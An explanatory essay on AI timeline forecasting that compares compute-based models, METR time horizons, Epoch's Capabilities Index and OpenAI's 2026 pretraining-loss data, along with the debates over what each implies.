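Epoch AI's GATE, announced in March 2025, models how automation affects the whole economy and how those effects feed back into AI development. With its median parameters, GATE gives 2034 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). GATE estimates the compute requirement as Cotra did, so the requirement is still a guess. The Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, an interview about GATE with its first author, Ege Erdil, discusses what evolution and the brain's efficiency imply about the requirement.

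### Using time horizons instead of the brain

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025 and a new forecasting model that December. For both, its forecasters extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. They argued that AI systems were now good enough that benchmark results were better evidence of how much compute AGI would require than comparisons with the brain.

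The December model first predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The forecasters guess what time horizon such a system would need, then use the past relationship between time horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute it would take. They also project how fast compute and staff will grow and how much AI will speed up research before then.

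The AI Futures Project had a good reason for choosing time horizons, since a trend in what AI can do is much more relevant to when AGI will arrive than the number of operations in a brain. However, only some of the model's parameters come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

One of these guesses is the time horizon AI would need to fully automate coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wondered whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, a difference of about ten doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months or so, those would take about three and a half years.

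The shape of the trend is also a guess. Kokotajlo expected each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last, because AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. If growth is steadily exponential instead and his other settings stay the same, the model's date for an Automated Coder becomes five years later, 2034.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticised this sensitivity. Kwa found that the parameter controlling whether doublings get easier could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

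Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and does without time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

f = 1 / (1 + (H / C)^v)

Here f is the automated share, C is effective compute, H is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v controls how steeply the share rises. The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032.

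Compute and algorithmic efficiency were growing about 2.6-fold and fivefold a year in Kwa's model, which multiplies effective compute by 13. The uncertain part is what that buys. Across his range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that is a wait of between 2.7 and 7.5 years. (This leaves out both the speed-up from AI doing research and the slower compute growth that Kwa expected from 2030.)

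Kwa called his inputs "educated guesses". He said the two main uncertainties in timelines were how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks. He still thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

### Changes in the models and in judgement

The AI Futures Project's dates also moved when its forecasters changed their equations. AI 2027 came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With Eli Lifland's median parameters and accelerating time horizons, that model gave January 2027. The December 2025 model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

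| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the two-year change came from fixing a bug. The old model had also assumed that research would not get harder as researchers used up the easier ideas. The forecasters said these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. Better measurements of inputs would not have revealed either mistake, but publishing the model made it possible to trace each one's effect.

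The forecasters also adjust the model's results. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and data shortages might slow progress. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said the AI 2027 scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

Estimates moved again in 2026. Within about three months of the new model's release, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project later moved the dates slightly earlier in another update.

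Its forecasters also give some weight to a much simpler calculation based on revenue. They estimated that leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, after

ln(100,000 / 20) / ln 4.1 ≈ 6 years

or around the end of 2031. Revenue is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually slowed down. The calculation also doesn't show what level of revenue would mean that AGI had arrived.

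### Two colleagues who disagreed by decades

Epoch AI's staff disagreed widely about timelines even though they worked with the same data. Two of them, Erdil and Barnett, discussed why in a recorded debate. Barnett thought he was probably among the most aggressive forecasters at Epoch, and Erdil was the most conservative.

Erdil and Barnett compared their median forecasts for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil's median for AI that could do any job that can be done remotely was about 30 years away, or around 2055.

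Erdil was also the first author of the GATE paper. Epoch announced the model on 21 March 2025 and released the debate a week later, as Grilo notes in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). The model's median parameters put AGI in 2034, about two decades before Erdil's own median date for remote work. The two milestones may differ, but Erdil evidently did not treat the model's date as his own forecast.

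Barnett said they shared an underlying model but had "different parameters". They agreed that compute was growing quickly, that this growth could not last much beyond about ten years, and that transformation was therefore more likely in the next decade than in any later one. They disagreed about what the compute would achieve.

Erdil estimated a 20–25% chance, assuming the compute-based model was right, that developers would build AI on a par with the human brain by 2030, using around 10^30 FLOP. He lowered this to about 15% to account for the chance that the model was wrong. He pointed out that leading AI systems had already used more training compute than the roughly 10^24 FLOP he estimated for a brain, but still didn't match people. Developers' methods must therefore be much less efficient than the brain's, and he did not know how to measure how quickly they were catching up. He also doubted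 that better algorithms could simply be counted as additional compute.

Barnett and Erdil disagreed about how soon AI would gain the abilities it still lacked. Barnett saw AI mastering one broad area after another: games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, then mathematics and reasoning. The remaining areas might include acting independently and handling images or robots. If only three or four remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that the advances so far had taken about nine orders of magnitude more compute, an increase developers could not repeat so quickly. He also expected new gaps to become visible as AI improved, since people had often thought that solving one particular problem would be enough and had always been wrong.

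Erdil thought the economy depended less on advanced mathematics than on common sense and agency, the ability to carry out a plan when circumstances change. He saw some progress on these, but no trend clear enough to extrapolate. One of his examples was a puzzle with a row of numbered files, one of which held a password. Opening a file cost a dollar, and the rules implied that the password was in the last file. Reasoning models opened files at random until they found it.

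Barnett was more impressed than Erdil by how quickly AI solved each new benchmark. On GPQA, for example, models went from little better than guessing to beating graduate students within about a year. Erdil thought many of these improvements fixed particular weaknesses, while models still failed other puzzles that people found equally easy. Barnett also took the weaknesses seriously. He had watched an AI agent get stuck in a loop on web pages that a chatbot could probably have explained how to navigate.

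These differences can produce decades of disagreement because compute growth is likely to slow. Suppose two people agree on every measurement, but one thinks AGI needs 10,000 times as much compute as the other does. If compute grows fourfold a year, their dates differ by less than seven years. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, their dates differ by about 23 years.

Erdil had already discussed the same subject with Cotra and Kokotajlo in *AI Timelines* in November 2023. Their median estimates of the time until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs were 40 years for Erdil, 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question.

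Evidence had brought Erdil's estimate for remote work down from 40 years to about 30, and he found revenue the most informative. In 2023 he thought the leading companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in a decade. By 2025 he expected them to reach that level in 2028 or 2029. Revenue measures how useful AI has become, which none of the four main inputs captures.

He also said that rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of agency would shorten his timeline. METR's time horizons now provide that kind of evidence. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that models were moving up through tasks that take people hours and would soon reach tasks that take a full day. This favours Barnett's view of how fast agency would improve, although METR's tasks are mostly in software and Erdil was thinking about the whole economy.

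### Checking Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 forecast was the best-known attempt to get an AGI date from measured inputs. By 2026, enough time had passed to compare its assumptions with what had happened. Nobody could check her median date directly because AGI had not arrived, but Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the date no longer seemed plausible, since most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

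Alexander used a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data. Most of Crox's criticisms applied to Cotra's model too. The yearly growth rates were:

| | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander did not state the expected growth in training compute in his text, but it follows from the other two figures in the column. The number 3.6 appears in each column by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but did not allow for longer training runs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute.

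Alexander put the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Counting from 2020 at a constant growth rate, crossing it would take 21.6 years at the expected 3.6-fold a year, until about 2042, and 11.7 years at the measured 10.7-fold, until about 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have raised the expected rate to about 8.3-fold a year and shortened the wait to 13 years.

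Crox's rerun of Davidson's model changed both the growth rates and the estimated compute requirement, and it gave a date of 2030 for full automation of the economy. Alexander attributed that date to Epoch's numbers, but the new growth rates alone moved it only from 2040, the date given by Davidson's preferred settings, to late 2034. The rest of the change came from the new compute requirement.

For that estimate, Crox guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put their training at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against the algorithms of 2022. Using Davidson's ideas about how automation increases with compute, he concluded that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, instead of Davidson's 10^36. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's figure of 2030 was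 an average that allowed for faster and slower scenarios.

He acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data. In his conservative scenario, AI could automate 1% of research tasks, the remaining gap was larger, and progress slowed sharply. That scenario gave a date of 2035 or 2036.

### A correctable error or a ruined forecast

On Alexander's favourable reading, Cotra's method worked and one input was wrong. She had expected compute to keep driving progress and had foreseen the investment boom. In her report, she separated algorithmic progress from everything else and warned that she had studied it least. When better measurements became available, other people could therefore find the error and calculate its effect, which they could not have done with a date based on overall judgement.

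The less favourable reading of the same facts is that one badly estimated number was enough to make a detailed report misleading. Alexander himself concluded that misestimating one parameter "can ruin the whole project". Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now considered most likely, and readers in 2020 could not have known which input would turn out to be wrong.

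The measured rate of algorithmic progress could also be wrong, though forecasters can keep correcting it. If algorithmic efficiency improves twofold a year instead of threefold, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 14 years. If it improves tenfold, which was Anson Ho's best guess, it takes less than eight.

A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong disputed the idea that Cotra had made only one serious mistake. Its author argued that estimating how much compute AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra's anchors had no reliable connection to the answer. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the method that produced them is unsound.

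Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, so the forecast barely changed if one kept only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days. He allowed that this might have been luck. The LessWrong author thought the extreme anchors should have made readers doubt the rest, much as an economist's forecast would lose credibility if it included absurd scenarios that happened to balance.

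They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had been right to expect new methods to make the calculation wrong. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do more computation while answering a question. The LessWrong author saw this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it gave developers a way to improve AI that Cotra's model didn't include. Alexander thought the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. He gave Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that AGI would come before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded sooner or because researchers invented something else.

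The rebuttal is right that better growth rates do not validate the anchors. Crox's rerun supports this less directly, since he had to replace Davidson's requirement with one 5,000 times lower to get his date. But the rebuttal goes too far in treating the outcome as known. Cotra's date looks wrong because newer forecasts give earlier dates, and those forecasts also rely on guesses about how much progress AGI needs.

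Faster growth makes errors in the requirement less important. A thousandfold error moves the date by more than five years at the 3.6-fold rate, but by about three at the 10.7-fold rate.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's article, identified a flaw in the comparison with the brain. As Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*, Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She had compared dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip with that of the brain. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020, and Schneider-Joseph argued that they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

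The choice of year matters because the model reduces the compute requirement for every year of algorithmic progress after 2020. Suppose someone had made the same comparisons in 2000 and started the reductions then. At the 1.3-fold rate a year that Cotra and Davidson expected, the requirement for 2020 would have been about 190 times lower. At Epoch's threefold rate, it would have been about 3.5 billion times lower, so the corrected growth rate makes the weakness in the starting estimate much more serious.

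## When training compute stopped tracking capability, 2024 to 2026

Forecasters who use effective compute assume they can roughly predict AI capability from measured inputs. Until 2024, training compute was a fairly good guide to which of a company's models would do best. Then developers found ways to improve models greatly after pretraining, and some of the largest gains in capability came with little or no increase in training compute.

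### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, sometimes at great length, before answering. Developers train this ability mainly with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems that have checkable answers. The model learns to break a problem into parts, check its work and try again when an approach fails.

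*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. The harness, the software that connects a model to tools, then lets the model apply that knowledge. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws cover only pretraining.

Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 200-token answer. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, it needs about a hundred times as much. None of this counts as training compute, so a database of training compute would list the same number for the model however long it spent on each question.

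### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 was a larger pretrained model that did not reason before answering, while GPT-5 could. In September, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which reversed the usual pattern for a new flagship model. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more.

GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That 13-point gap is larger than the 11-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out almost two years apart.

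The most likely explanation is that extra compute at that time improved a model more in post-training than in pretraining. Larger pretraining runs still improved models. GPT-4.5 scored about seven points higher than the latest version of the earlier GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. But o1 had scored 142 two months before GPT-4.5 came out. Compute was still a reasonable guide for comparing models trained in similar ways, but ranking by compute put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order.

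### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark cannot track AI for long. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and later models all score close to 100% on an easy one. The ECI avoids this by using item response theory, a statistical method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different tests. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

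where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, a model at 140 should score 50%, and a model at 150 should score 73%.

Epoch estimates all these values together, choosing those that best reproduce the published scores. Models do not all need to take the same tests. An old model that took only easy benchmarks can be compared with a new one that took only hard ones, as long as other models took both kinds. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, adds that Anthropic uses its own version with both internal and public benchmarks.

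The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from these. The formula also determines what counts as an equal step, so a ten-point gain may represent a different amount of improvement at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Stretching or compressing part of the scale would change how fast progress appears.

Older scores are particularly uncertain. GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 115 to 133, a range nearly as wide as the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

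### The acceleration in 2024

The best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller change in METR's time horizons, which began growing 40% faster that October. A 40% speed-up would shorten a doubling time from seven months to five.

GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the pace of progress before April 2024, the improvement between the two models would have taken about a year longer.

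In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was more than noise, using four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that combined several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This method penalises a complicated curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly.

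The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the data were not enough to determine the exact growth rate or whether progress would keep speeding up.

They also could not show which change in training was responsible, because within a few months companies had begun using more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning, and spending more computation on each answer.

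The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have focused on in reinforcement learning. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

Progress was fast even though it was not accelerating. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted models' benchmark results into time horizons, measured by how long the tasks would take a person, and found that these had doubled about every five months. GPT-4's horizon was 24 minutes in June 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.9 hours a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 38 hours in February 2026. Those figures imply that horizons doubled every 5.3 months in the first year and every 4.6 months after that, which is close to a constant rate.

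The contrast with WeirdML limits what the other three measures can show. Those measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much. The ECI and time horizons also cover similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

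nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous blogger who had criticised Cotra's report, argued in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was a change at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If this is right, each company sped up once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Forecasters would not be able to tell from industry-wide trends in compute or chips when a particular company was about to do so.

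### What time horizons add

Time horizons are easier to interpret than ECI points because their units are minutes and hours. Understanding AI gives the following figures from METR:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |

Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon doubled every 6.3 months on average. Between o1 and GPT-5, it doubled every 3.7 months.

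The speed-up in ability may have been even greater. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

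Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easy range, while all of GPT-5's gain over o1 was above that range and took much less time.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. Some of METR's tasks had few successful human attempts and some had none, so their lengths are uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remained untested.

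In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were still growing rapidly, doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, and were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

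### Whether the input data could have predicted this

No change in the measured inputs in 2024 would have predicted the acceleration in capability. Training compute for frontier models kept growing at about its usual rate, and chip sales grew more slowly than in 2023. A forecaster extrapolating these trends would have expected capability to keep improving at about its old rate.

A new training method should count as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. But researchers measure efficiency only by its results, so they couldn't credit reasoning models to better algorithms until those models existed. If GPT-5 performs better than GPT-4.5 with less compute, a researcher can always say that efficiency rose by enough to explain the difference. That is useful for describing what happened, but it would not have helped anyone predict it in 2023.

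Defenders of compute-based forecasting can argue that compute still drove the gains, but through post-training. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge amounts of text. Companies also need chips to test which methods work and to run reasoning models, which write longer answers. Chip sales boomed in 2023, so companies had far more computing power when they began developing these models.

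This is true of what companies needed, but it does not make training compute a good predictor of capability. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Chip sales data showed that companies would have more computing power, but not that they would find such a productive new use for it.

The reply is stronger as a prediction about later progress. Suppose a company spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. It can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling its total training compute:

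(1 + 1) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 2

For a while, then, ability could rise quickly although total compute hardly grew. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning requires 5.5 times as much compute in total:

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

If reinforcement learning continues to need such large increases, total compute should become a better guide to capability again, and progress may slow once companies have used up the gains that take little compute. Progress had not clearly slowed by March 2026, when Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro an ECI score of 159, nine points more than GPT-5 seven months earlier. That is about 15 points a year, still well above the pace before 2024.

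Laws that use compute thresholds face a similar problem, because a fixed threshold catches fewer of the capable models as efficiency improves. Training compute still separates very large projects from small ones. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10^26 FLOP model three years later with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A training-compute threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who thought limits based on how well a model predicts text would be much better than limits based only on compute. Tenobrus's reason was that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from efficiency.

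### OpenAI's data on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is an intermediate measure between the inputs to training and a model's abilities. It measures the trained model and depends on how much compute and data the developer used and how well the developer used them. Companies had rarely published it for their best models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that companies should use the measure to compare progress and agree on shared safety standards, and that this mattered more than keeping the figures secret from competitors.

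The figures are log-perplexities, another name for loss. As Raschka explains, each is an average over the correct next tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(p)

Raising e to this number gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

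OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5). A later model, at about 0.76 (2.1), began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times the earlier rate.

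The chart plots each model's loss against its date. Raschka wanted the same data plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Without that plot, outsiders can see that pretraining improved quickly but cannot divide the improvement among compute, data and algorithms.

### Explanations for the faster fall

AI systems might be helping companies find better training methods sooner. METR investigated this at Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). Outside readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have little chance to examine the reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

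Even if OpenAI had sped up as much as Anthropic, a doubling would not explain OpenAI's sevenfold change. nostalgebraist also suspected that Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning and had little to do with AI agents helping its researchers.

OpenAI may have been catching up on delayed scaling after a period when its pretraining barely improved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. GPT-4.5 did better, but most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training.

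The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thought this should be the default explanation, writing in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then released a model known as Spud around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problems it had been having with large training runs, applied the methods it had developed in the meantime, and then quickly used the computing power it had accumulated.

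A rough calculation supports this. If the compute available for training grows fourfold a year but a company's pretraining runs stay the same size for two years, its next run can be 16 times as large. Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, that would multiply loss by

16^(−0.05) ≈ 0.87

Loss would fall from 0.90 to about 0.78, most of the way to the level at which OpenAI's models began producing important mathematics. The exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that a few delayed increases in compute could lower loss a lot without any unusual advance in research.

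The older data points in the same direction. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a year at most. If it had kept falling by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026, and OpenAI had not yet reached 0.70. The steep fall in 2026 therefore made up only part of the ground lost during the flat period. (Returns from scaling normally diminish, so a constant pace after GPT-4 would have been surprising.)

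The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the bend might also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted its test set was small.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher. This could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the earlier trend look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

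The choice of test text also matters. The test set is code, so a developer that trains a model on more code could lower its score without improving its general ability as much. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous decisions that may produce some of the gains.

The figure of seven is not exact either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The size of the acceleration is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that OpenAI's measured loss fell faster in 2026.

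Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies' losses were measured on different text, so they are not directly comparable, but their rates of change are still informative. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

This makes it less likely that an error specific to OpenAI's data is the whole explanation, and it fits the view that OpenAI had fallen behind and caught up. Faster research may also have contributed. If delayed scaling was the main cause, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, but the steep trend should continue if research has permanently sped up.

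### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki had suggested that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In his reply, Kaplan welcomed the data but argued that loss was an incomplete basis for these limits because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

His clearest example used OpenAI's own models. As Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes, GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on a capability index were 127 and 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and the scores for two other models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, and Epoch's own are close to them:

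| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but only the third most capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

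These differences are too large to dismiss as noise in the index. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone who knew only each model's loss would have missed one of the largest improvements in AI since GPT-4.

According to oaoage, Anthropic also objected that a company could change its loss by altering its training or the test format. It argued that limits on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic preferred to combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

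### When loss and ability change at different times

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their loss barely changed. In 2026, their loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching acceleration. Both results count against using loss as a proxy for capability.

In December 2026, three METR researchers suggested an explanation for this. A model's benchmark results depend on how well its base model predicts text and how effectively it uses additional reasoning tokens. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so improving either one can raise the score. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens at first and from better pretraining later, with their combined effect rising fairly steadily throughout.

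The explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers offered it only as a hypothesis. A direct test would compare models on the same tasks with strict limits on how many tokens they could write. If the hypothesis is right, models with better pretraining should benefit most when the limits are tight, and models that reason well should pull ahead as the limits rise.

Loss is still useful for some forecasts. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says developers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it is hard to know what a given loss means for the tasks people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

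Pachocki linked 0.76 to mathematical discoveries after they had been made, so the link does not contradict this. His one advance prediction was that further transformative abilities would appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months on METR's recent trend, or more than three years at the earlier rate. But he did not say which abilities to expect, so reaching that level would not by itself show whether he was right.
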